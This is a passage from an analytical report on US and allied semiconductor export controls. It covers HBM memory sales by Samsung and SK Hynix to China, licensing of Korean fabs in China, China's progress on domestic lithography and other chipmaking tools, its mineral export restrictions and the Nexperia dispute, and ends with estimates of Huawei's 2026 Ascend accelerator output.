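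Samsung and SK Hynix make HBM with American technology, so the Foreign Direct Product Rule applies to them, as it does to TSMC. They need an American licence to send HBM to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need one to ship it to any other country if they know that the buyer has its headquarters in China. BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for sales to Chinese buyers and approve them for sales to companies from elsewhere that operate in China.

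A narrow exception covers slower memory, with a density below 3.3. A company from the United States or a closely allied country may ship it to a packaging plant in China without a licence if the designer of the finished chip buys the memory without a distributor and the chip generally stays below the performance limits for AI chips. If the packaging company is not from the United States or an allied country, it must also send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside them. A discrepancy of more than 1% stops further shipments until the exporter has resolved it or, failing that, reported it to BIS.

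BIS did not apply the new control to HBM already packaged with a processor, because it thought the existing limits on finished chips were sufficient. It also required no licence for sales to non-Chinese distributors in most other countries, unless the seller knew the memory was going to a Chinese company. Both decisions avoided restricting ordinary trade, but they meant Samsung could lawfully sell HBM to a distributor that later broke the rules.

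### The stockpile

Exporters had until 31 December to comply with the new control. Chinese buyers had expected it for months because American officials and the press had discussed it openly.

Epoch AI estimates that more than 10 million stacks were stockpiled, or roughly 13 million in its detailed model. Patel and colleagues had earlier published the same 13 million figure, so the two estimates are probably not independent. They attribute 11.4 million stacks, or 88%, to direct sales by Samsung, including the 7 million it shipped between the announcement and the deadline. They write that Samsung had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western accelerators and sold to Chinese customers who passed the memory on to Huawei.

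Those 7 million stacks alone could equip 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, more than all the Ascend chips that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in 2025. Each 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks for its 128 gigabytes of memory, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if every package worked, or 1.3 million at the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes. The older 910B needs only four stacks. Epoch AI's overall range is 1 to 2 million Ascend chips.

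In its model, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the memory stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. It estimates that by the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which took about 7.6 million stacks, allowing for failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs.

The stockpile also became less useful as Huawei's designs changed. Most of it was eight-layer stacks of HBM2E, an older generation of memory. The Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 2026 accelerator meant for tasks that need fast memory, requires 24-gigabyte stacks that are at least as fast as HBM3, the next generation. Huawei can therefore use its old Samsung memory to keep making the 910C but not the 950DT, its best new chip.

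Patel and colleagues describe the control as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E. That does not fit the text of the rule, since BIS said all HBM stacks in production exceeded the limit, and HBM2E was in production. From 31 December 2024, Samsung would have needed a licence to sell HBM2E to Chinese buyers.

According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials in the 2025 trade talks asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This suggests that the HBM shortage is real.

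### What is known of later smuggling

In the best-documented allegation, Patel and colleagues say that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, both listed in Taiwan, supplied China with HBM attached to chips that did not work. If so, the chips were presumably meant to make the memory look like part of a finished processor, which the HBM control does not cover. BIS exempted only packages whose main function is processing, so a package whose processor does not work should not qualify, but an inspector would have to test the chip to find that out.

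Patel and colleagues reported this trade to officials in January 2025 and later made it public. They believed it then stopped, because the companies' revenue returned to normal, but they did not think all HBM smuggling had ended. Epoch AI's later model assumes that some continued into 2026.

Epoch AI estimates the volume of smuggled HBM from the two companies' monthly revenue reports. It treats revenue above their usual level as income from smuggled HBM, converts that income to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes 80% of the memory goes to Huawei. Its estimate for 2026 is enough memory for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each. Supplying that many chips would bring the companies at least $115 million in extra revenue, or about $180 million if a fifth of the memory went to other buyers and a fifth of the packages failed.

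That method could overestimate or underestimate the amount of memory smuggled. Some of the revenue may have come from lawful sales, and smugglers may have charged more than $15 per gigabyte. At $30, the same revenue would represent half as much memory. But the method would also miss smugglers that don't publish monthly accounts. Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative". It estimates that smuggled memory was enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025, far fewer than the stockpile supplied. It considers smuggling on a very large scale implausible. For example, smuggling ten times China's expected domestic supply to Huawei in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion.

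### American tools for Korean plants in China

Samsung makes NAND, the storage memory that keeps data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. Xi'an accounts for roughly 35 to 40% of Samsung's NAND output, according to *U.S. Pulls Chip-Tool Waivers for Samsung and SK Hynix in China* on the news aggregator Particle.news, but neither Samsung nor any other first-hand source confirms that share.

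The October 2022 rule would have cut off these plants, as well as Chinese-owned fabs, from new American machines. SK Hynix had only recently taken control of the Dalian plant, which it had agreed in 2020 to buy from Intel for $9 billion. BIS gave the Korean companies a waiver in October 2022, then replaced it in October 2023 with a lasting exemption under its "validated end-user" programme. The programme, which dates from 2007, lets approved factories in China and India receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

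Both Korean companies were already in the programme, SK Hynix since 2010 and Samsung since 2013, but only for limited lists of goods. The new authorisation, published in the Federal Register (2023), covered everything under American export jurisdiction that Samsung needed for NAND in Xi'an and SK Hynix needed for DRAM in Wuxi, except EUV scanners and their parts, software and technology. In return, factories in the programme must use the goods only for civilian purposes, let the US government approve their customers, and submit plans for protecting the technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023). Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, called the authorisation consistent with a "close partnership" with South Korea.

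His successor, Jeffrey Kessler, took the opposite view. On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the exemptions, which it called a "Biden-era loophole" that put American companies at a disadvantage. It noted that no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025). BIS intended to grant licences to keep existing plants running, but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. The formal notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) withdrew the exemptions for Samsung's Xi'an company, SK Hynix's Wuxi company and the Dalian company, which still bore Intel's name.

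Jie (2025) reported in *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* that the decision raised fears of disrupted production in South Korea. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the United States of "selfishness". The US government averted the disruption by approving licences for 2026 one day before the exemptions ended, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*.

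| Period | Authorisation | What suppliers could ship |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2022 | Temporary waiver | American equipment for existing Korean plants |
| October 2023 to December 2025 | Validated end-user status | For Xi'an and Wuxi, everything needed except EUV |
| 2026 | Annual licence | Certain equipment in limited quantities, none for upgrades or expansion |
| 2027 | Under negotiation in November 2026 | Undecided |

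Under annual licences, a plant can keep running but falls behind its competitors. Memory makers cut their costs by fitting more data onto each wafer. If a competitor's newer process stores 30% more on a wafer that costs the same to make, its cost per gigabyte is 23% lower. A Korean plant that may replace its machines but not improve them will eventually lose money unless a shortage keeps prices high. In 권 (2026), *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민*, a Korean industry expert similarly argues that the companies' Chinese plants do not make their most advanced products, but have a large output and need regular upgrades to bring down costs.

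### The dispute over Dalian

SK Hynix tested the new policy in 2026. Its American subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and total investment could reach $100 billion. SK Hynix wanted to help pay for the plants by making more NAND in Dalian, where it had an empty cleanroom, the dust-free hall in which a fab operates. It needed American machines to expand production there.

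People familiar with the talks told Reuters that Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August (*SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*, AsiaOne, 2026). The officials liked the New York plan, but in late October Kessler repeated that he did not want more American tools going to China for upgrades or expansion. The company also needed the Treasury to waive its limits on investment in China, but the Treasury was waiting for the Commerce Department to decide.

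According to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, SK Hynix argued that it would only be putting equipment into an existing cleanroom, not building a new plant. This argument is weak under the policy BIS announced in 2025, which concerns capacity, because filling an empty cleanroom with machines expands capacity. SK Hynix's stronger argument was that the United States would get two factories in exchange.

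Local officials told Reuters that by early December Solidigm had given up its option to lease the land in Marcy. In *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) presents this as proof that American controls defeat American industrial policy. The stalled licences were probably the main reason Solidigm gave up the option, since it had made the project depend on them. Money was also tight, partly because SK Hynix had stopped considering a stock-market listing for Solidigm in October, citing market conditions. Solidigm says it is still looking at sites around the world and has made no decision.

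권 reported that neither Samsung nor SK Hynix had received its equipment licence for 2027 as of 9 December. A defence bill published on 8 December would exempt existing plants owned by non-Chinese companies from its new restrictions, but those plants would still need the annual licences.

### Seoul's own policy

South Korea has not matched the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines. The most likely reasons are commercial. Its most important contribution to AI accelerators is memory, which American law already covers, so a Korean ban would add little. It could also lead China to retaliate against Samsung and SK Hynix, which have billions of dollars' worth of factories there. South Korean officials remember that China punished Korean businesses after South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system.

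Staying out also has a disadvantage for South Korea, which is not among the 33 countries exempt from the American rules on foreign-made chipmaking tools. A Korean toolmaker may therefore need an American licence to ship a listed machine to China. South Korea has largely left this decision to the United States, whereas Japan and the Netherlands kept control over their companies' exports by writing their own rules.

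The US Trade Representative has also accused South Korea of building too much industrial capacity and is pursuing tariffs over it, though the latest proposal leaves out chips. The expert whom 권 interviewed thinks the government should lead the negotiations, because Samsung and SK Hynix can hardly criticise American policy.

Lee (2026) goes further in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, arguing that Washington wants Korean companies to invest in the United States while it restricts the Chinese business that helps pay for the investment. Beijing has noticed the tension, and in November the Global Times urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Lee accepts that China has an obvious interest in dividing the allies but thinks the complaint has some merit.

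South Korea controls know-how much more strictly than products. Its Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, passed in 2006, lets the government designate "national core technologies", including important memory processes. Companies need approval to transfer such technology abroad if they developed it with state research funds, and otherwise must notify the government. The law applies to transfers to any foreign country and mainly protects Korean industry's lead. Samsung was able to sell 7 million finished memory stacks to China under this law, although it would stop an engineer from taking the company's DRAM process there.

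Prosecutors have repeatedly used South Korea's secrecy laws in cases involving CXMT. In January 2024 they charged a former Samsung manager with passing information about Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process to CXMT, and a Seoul court sentenced him to seven years in prison in February 2025. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the leak of a newer DRAM process. These cases concern the memory dies rather than how they are stacked to make HBM, but CXMT needs good DRAM before it can make good HBM.

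Prosecutions can only slow this kind of transfer. Patel and colleagues attribute CXMT's rapid progress to strong Chinese engineering, to staff hired away from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and to toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which taught it parts of the process. An engineer who changes jobs without taking protected information may not break any law, and Korean courts have little power over what an American or Japanese supplier explains to its customer.

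### Weak link or compliant supplier

The argument that South Korea is the weak link rests mainly on the stockpile. Because Samsung supplied most of it, Patel and colleagues want the United States to work much more closely with South Korea on enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security also had some concerns about companies in the country, since some of the 140 organisations it added to the Entity List in December 2024 were listed under South Korea.

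But Samsung appears to have made its December 2024 sales legally, during a grace period that BIS had granted. An immediate ban would have prevented those 7 million shipments without any new Korean law. The alleged smuggling since then ran through companies listed in Taiwan. South Korean export officers have no authority there, although they could press Samsung to check its distributors more carefully.

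The machines for making HBM in China also come largely from other countries. Epoch AI notes that American rules restrict Lam Research's tools for etching HBM's vertical wires but not Tokyo Electron's, and Patel and colleagues say that CXMT can still buy leading equipment for this step from Japanese suppliers. Japan is therefore the more useful gap in the controls for a Chinese company trying to replace Korean memory.

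On balance, South Korea was the largest source of leakage in 2024 but is probably not the weakest point in the controls now. Its two memory makers have strong reasons to obey American rules, because BIS decides every year whether their Chinese plants may receive new equipment. Their distributors have no such plants and so lack this reason to comply. A Korean rule requiring Samsung and SK Hynix to trace each HBM stack to its final buyer would address that problem more directly than copying the Dutch or Japanese machine list.

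## China's own chipmaking tools and its pressure on supplier states, 2023 to 2026

Export controls on machines stop working once Chinese fabs can buy equivalent machines at home. Chinese toolmakers have made a lot of progress towards that in etching and deposition, but they still supply almost no advanced lithography machines or photoresist. Meanwhile, Beijing has used its near-monopolies, mostly in minerals, to pressure the countries that supply its fabs.

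### What Chinese toolmakers can replace

Domestic equipment made up 35% of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The government's target had been 30%. The share differs greatly by type of tool.

| Type | Main Chinese suppliers | Chinese share of purchases in China |
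|---|---|---|
| Etching | AMEC, Naura | Over 40% (2025) |
| Deposition | Naura, AMEC | Over 40% (2025) |
| Cleaning | ACM Research | No comparable figure |
| Inspection and measurement | SiCarrier | 25% (2025) |
| Lithography, all types | SMEE | 18% (2025) |
| Photoresist for DUV scanners | Several small firms | Under 1% |

The association's figures for etching and deposition seem high compared with CSET's, which give Chinese firms 11% of the world's dry etching sales and 7% of its deposition sales in 2024. If China buys about 40% of the world's equipment and its toolmakers sell almost entirely at home, those shares equal roughly 28% of Chinese purchases for dry etching and 18% for deposition. Either Chinese toolmakers grew very fast in 2025, or the association counts differently, perhaps by number of machines rather than by price.

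Memory makers offer better evidence that Chinese tools are replacing foreign ones. YMTC bought about half its equipment from US suppliers before American restrictions hit it in 2022. It is now moving towards fabs built mostly with Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). YMTC makes NAND, which depends more on deep etching and many layers of film than on the finest lithography, so its success is weaker evidence that SMIC could do the same for logic chips.

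Ling (2025), in *China semiconductor crisis breeds opportunity*, describes Naura as having the widest range of tools, while AMEC concentrates on dry etching and deposition and ACM Research on cleaning. Naura's revenue was 27.1 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6 billion yuan in all of 2020. Tom's Hardware ranks Naura fifth in the world by 2025 sales, ahead of KLA, but that is very unlikely to be right because KLA's revenue is more than $12 billion a year. ACM Research, which is based in California but does most of its business in China, sold $901 million of equipment in 2025.

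Inspection tools are harder to replace. An older study, CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, named inspection and lithography among the weakest areas for Chinese firms. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company with close links to Huawei, showed about 30 tools, including measuring instruments, at a trade fair in March 2025 and had reportedly taken more than 10 billion yuan in orders by that September. A product shown at a trade fair may still be years from finding defects reliably on a 7 nm line, and SiCarrier has published little about how its machines perform.

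Photoresist may be a more immediate weakness for China than machines. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the resist used with immersion scanners, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Resist typically spoils within about a year, so fabs cannot stockpile it for a decade as they can machines. China would therefore not have durable domestic production if its own scanners still depended on Japanese resist.

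### State money and the 50% rule

The third phase of the Big Fund, China's main national chip fund, has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is an explicit target. Provincial and city governments add more money. Shenzhen's government, for example, supports SiCarrier and its lithography affiliate Yuliangsheng.

The government also requires chipmakers seeking state approval to build or expand a plant to show through their procurement tenders that at least half of the new equipment will be Chinese, GDN Online reported in December 2025. The authorities have never published this rule. They grant waivers for advanced fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools*, partly because China cannot produce enough lithography machines. The rule therefore increases the use of domestic tools mainly in factories that make older chips. Using the tools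 there can still help advanced fabs, because toolmakers find and fix faults by watching their machines process real wafers.

In March 2026, despite strong sales of Chinese tools, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software firm Empyrean described the country's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" and called for consolidation. The government seems to have already begun merging competing lithography teams.

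### Domestic immersion scanners

SMEE, a state-backed firm founded in Shanghai in 2002, was for two decades China's only serious maker of scanners. It has sold few for the demanding steps of chipmaking. It steadily sold machines that use 365 nm light, mostly for packaging, and moved that business into a separate company, AMIES, in 2025. SMEE built a prototype 193 nm dry scanner for 90 nm chips in 2011. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* found no commercial sales of it, though Tom's Hardware describes the machine as in mass production by May 2025.

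A government contract from December 2025 is firmer evidence of what SMEE can deliver. The company agreed to supply a 248 nm scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm for about 110 million yuan ($16 million). That overlay error is more than six times the 2.4 nm threshold in the Dutch and Japanese controls on immersion scanners. SMEE has since claimed that more than 90% of the key components in its wafer production systems are Chinese and that the systems are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). High local content is much easier to reach in a dry scanner than in an immersion scanner, so the claim is little evidence of progress towards 7 nm chips.

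Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, moved faster. SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner by September 2025, according to the Financial Times. The newspaper compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from around 2008.

In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that an unnamed state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. The next day Reuters, citing a single source, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders had set it up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan in capital, and it had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It planned about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT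 as customers.

Accounts differ on whether the first machines had arrived by then. Reuters wrote that delivery was expected during 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported two days later that Aishengna had already delivered five and that fabs were testing them. In either case, customers were not yet using the scanners for volume production.

The machine is meant for the 28 nm generation of chips and could reportedly reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. Aishengna has not published the machine's overlay or speed, which determine whether multi-patterning would work at an acceptable yield. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output in 2026 to delays in component supply. Japan could probably slow the programme further by restricting those parts.

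ASML's shares fell 8% on the news, although the company deploys about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year. China's share of its system sales had already dropped, from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026. Earlier stockpiling and tighter export controls are more likely causes of that drop than Chinese scanners, because fabs had received at most a handful of the Chinese machines.

### A working machine and a production machine

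A fab needs a scanner that prints the same pattern on thousands of wafers a day, aligns every layer to within a few nanometres and rarely stops, whereas a prototype only has to print a pattern. JP Morgan's analysts made this point about Aishengna, saying that what matters is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs".

An ASML scanner that processes 330 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 7,100 wafer passes a day. A new Chinese scanner that processed 100 an hour and ran half the time would make 1,200, so the 20 machines planned for 2027 would together do the work of fewer than four ASML scanners. The Chinese machine's speed and running time here are invented for illustration, but early scanners are usually far slower and less reliable than established ones.

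China has an estimated 350 immersion scanners from ASML. If Aishengna built 20 scanners a year, it would need more than 17 years to replace them, even if its machines were as good as ASML's.

### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The team, which included former ASML engineers, finished it in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus.

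An EUV scanner has to generate the light, guide it to the wafer with mirrors, and hold the wafer and photomask in exact alignment while it prints. According to two people who knew the project, the Shenzhen machine produces EUV light, and an institute in Changchun managed to feed that light into the optical system. The machine had not made a working chip by the time of the report, and a Tom's Hardware survey of the programme in August 2026 still listed the first exposed wafer as a future milestone.

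Reuters' sources named optics as the main obstacle. Carl Zeiss takes months to produce the mirrors for an ASML machine, and the Chinese team has struggled to obtain comparable optics. It has relied partly on components salvaged from older ASML machines, parts bought second-hand through intermediaries, and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble scanner components. These methods can produce one machine for research, but probably not a steady supply of machines.

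China's EUV light sources are also too weak. ASML's source fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light. A Chinese team under Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist, uses a similar method and converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into usable light, but a commercial machine requires roughly 5.5%. A team in Harbin instead produces the plasma with an electrical discharge assisted by a laser. Its source has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines, so each exposure would take about six times as long with the same resist and mirrors. The laser does some of the initial heating, so the electrodes wear out less quickly than in older discharge sources, but the method still trails ASML's in power and reliability, according to a Chinese outlet cited by TrendForce.

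China's government wants working chips from the EUV prototype by 2028. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers first sold chips made on its EUV machines in 2019.

### When either machine could serve mass production

The most detailed public forecast, by the AI Futures Project, assumes that China will need about as long as ASML did. For immersion scanners that can make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale, it measures the delay in two ways:

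1. The world's industry took 30 years from the first DUV research tool in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. Counting 30 years from SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Counting 27 years, the time from ASML's first 248 nm scanner, from SMEE's own first such machine in 2011 gives 2038.
2. Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembles ASML's machines of about 2007. ASML needed another 8 years to ship a scanner that could make 7 nm chips, and TSMC was producing them after 11. This gives 2033 to 2036.

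The same methods give 2037 to 2044 for EUV production at 5 nm. These methods rest on the history of a single company, so the forecasts are less precise than their narrow ranges suggest. The news about Aishengna hardly changes the forecast, because it already accounted for Yuliangsheng's plan for mass production in 2027.

China could develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners faster than ASML did because it knows which approaches worked. ASML, for example, tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin. China can also hire experienced engineers, steal designs and fund suppliers that have no commercial reason to invest. But ASML could draw on Zeiss and TRUMPF, which already led the world in optics and lasers, and could test its machines with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, whereas Chinese fabs have avoided domestic scanners wherever they could buy from ASML.

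Other forecasts come mostly from analysts and academics who have published less of their reasoning. UBS based its estimate partly on a rise in Chinese patents for light sources and lasers. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave his forecast in March 2026. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University. Another Korean academic, Kwon Seok-joon of Sungkyunkwan University, is more optimistic in TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts "Chinese ASML" by 2030* (2026), although he said "within a decade" and the year 2030 appears only in the headline.

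| Forecaster | What would be achieved | When |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | Volume production of immersion scanners | 2028 to 2031 |
| Patel | Fully domestic DUV scanners, pre-commercial EUV | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm production on domestic immersion scanners | 2032 to 2038 |
| Kwon | A "Chinese ASML" | By about 2036 |
| Ahn | EUV for high-volume production | Unlikely before 2036 |
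| UBS | EUV scanners | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 5 nm production on domestic EUV scanners | 2037 to 2044 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of milestone. UBS forecasts when China can build immersion scanners in volume, not when fabs can use them to make 7 nm chips at a reasonable cost. It also puts China about where ASML was in 2004. If the AI Futures Project had started from that point, its second method would have given 2037 to 2040 for 7 nm production. China could therefore build scanners in volume by UBS's early date and still wait a long time for accelerators made with them.

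In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in lithography, thinks even 2030 is too early for Chinese immersion scanners of the restricted kind. The engineer says Nikon builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still cannot get them into advanced fabs, because the decisive advantage lies with whoever controls the specification that fabs design their processes around. According to this account, as long as ASML may sell China some immersion scanners, Chinese fabs will prefer them, and a domestic maker will not get the chance to improve its own. ASML also learns from data its machines generate in daily use, which a newcomer lacks and even the fabs running the machines cannot see. The engineer thinks Chinese planners wrongly treat lithography like the other machines they have copied, and traces their failures back almost two decades.

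The comparison with Nikon is useful but incomplete, because Intel and TSMC were free to choose ASML, whereas SMIC cannot legally buy ASML's best immersion scanners and the state can order it to use a Chinese one. The argument about data is stronger, since 20 machines produce far less experience than 350. The engineer opposes a ban on servicing for the same reason, as it could give Chinese toolmakers access to ASML's installed machines. Chinese scanners will probably be making some older chips by 2030, but large-scale 7 nm production on them before the early 2030s would be a surprise.

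### The American allegation of June 2026

All of these forecasts assume that China does not have a complete ASML EUV scanner. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML executives in several meetings that one might be operating in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Senior officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped EUV-related components and transport equipment to China (Loizos, 2026, *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*).

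ASML told Reuters it had never sent China an EUV machine or any part made specifically for one. Shah, Dey and Peverieri's *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* also quotes the Dutch foreign ministry as saying it enforced its licensing rules very strictly. ASML circulated a document in Washington that said there was no indication of an EUV system in China. The Next Web pointed out that the company would risk a great deal by breaking the rules for one customer.

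Many in the industry doubted the claim on practical grounds. Liu (2026) explains in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that an EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes and needs long installation and constant service. Hiding one would require many people to keep quiet, including some with the skills to run it.

The US government has published no evidence of a complete machine in China, and the allegation remains unproven. The claim about components is more plausible, because Reuters had reported six months earlier that the Shenzhen prototype contained parts from older ASML machines. ASML's denial covers only its own shipments, so it could be true even if other sellers had passed EUV parts to China.

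### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has had more success in threatening foreign supply chains than in replacing ASML. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch order on scanners was published, China's commerce ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium and around 60% of its refined germanium. Gallium is used in radio and power chips, and germanium in fibre optics and infrared lenses, but neither is essential to the logic dies in AI accelerators.

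China exported no gallium or germanium in August 2023, then resumed sales under licence. On 3 December 2024, a day after the American rule on HBM and foreign-made tools, it banned exports of both metals to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete Chinese ban on the two would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, a small share of its output. The price of germanium nearly doubled in 2024, but no supplier state dropped its controls. The Netherlands and Japan both widened theirs in September 2024, and the Dutch did so again in January 2025.

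Rare earths gave China far more leverage. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven of them and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers use these magnets in motors throughout a vehicle, and toolmakers use them to move wafer stages. China's magnet exports in May were 74% lower than a year before. Ford shut a plant in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan. In late May the United States responded by restricting chip design software, but it lifted the restrictions in early July after the two governments agreed to restore the supply of magnets.

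On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider export controls, modelled on the American Foreign Direct Product Rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would have decided case by case on licence applications for use in logic chips at 14 nm and finer, in advanced memory, and in the machines that make them. This could have affected ASML, TSMC and Samsung.

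The threat changed American policy. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended its extension of the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China also suspended its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States until 27 November 2026. It kept the licence requirement from April 2025, so it could still slow deliveries again. The United States kept its restrictions on chipmaking machines, which suggests that Beijing's leverage had limits.

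### Pressure on Japan

China threatened Japan over chipmaking tools before it took open measures. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had warned of severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of machines. Toyota had told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to critical minerals. Japan's revised control list still took effect that month, but Japan has not copied the American ban on servicing. Fear of retaliation and the interests of Tokyo Electron may be among the reasons.

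China's 2026 measures against Japan arose from a different dispute. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify Japanese military action. On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and to any buyer that might use them to strengthen Japan's armed forces. The next day it opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit silicon films. In February it barred exports of dual-use goods to 20 named Japanese organisations.

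The Nomura Research Institute estimated that losing Chinese rare earths for three months would cost Japan about 660 billion yen, or 0.11% of its annual output. That estimate assumes a full stoppage, which would have gone well beyond a ban aimed at military uses. Takaichi refused to withdraw the remark and won a large majority in the February election. The measures did not lead Japan to loosen its controls on chipmaking machines.

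### Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia began with a Dutch intervention in the company, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use by the hundred in every vehicle. Wingtech has been on the US Entity List since December 2024. According to Dutch court records, American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid the same restrictions.

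On 30 September 2025, a day after the United States extended its Entity List to subsidiaries, the Dutch minister used a 1952 law to gain the power to block Nexperia's decisions. He cited serious management failures and the risk that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside management.

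China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. About 70% of the chips that Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, so the ban cut off most of its output. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and later estimated the loss to its annual operating profit at 150 billion yen, about $1 billion.

China began to exempt chips for civilian use in November, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order, calling this a gesture of goodwill. The Dutch retreat under pressure was only partial, because the court's measures against Zhang stayed in force, and in February 2026 the judges ordered a full investigation of the company. The Dutch government also did not loosen its licensing of ASML's scanners, and on 15 November the strictest part of the Dutch scanner list became law throughout the EU.

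## How many AI chips China can make: 2026 output and forecasts to 2030

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and its chips are much faster, so Huawei's total output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. SMIC will need foreign scanners for years to produce Huawei's logic dies, but it already has enough scanners for this volume, and Huawei's immediate shortage is of memory.

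### Counting chips by their memory

Huawei does not publish production figures, so Epoch AI estimated its chip output from its memory supply. Epoch AI listed the memory sources available to Huawei, matched each one to the chip that could use it, and calculated how many chips the memory would be enough for.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
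| Ascend 910C | Samsung stockpile of 2024 and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

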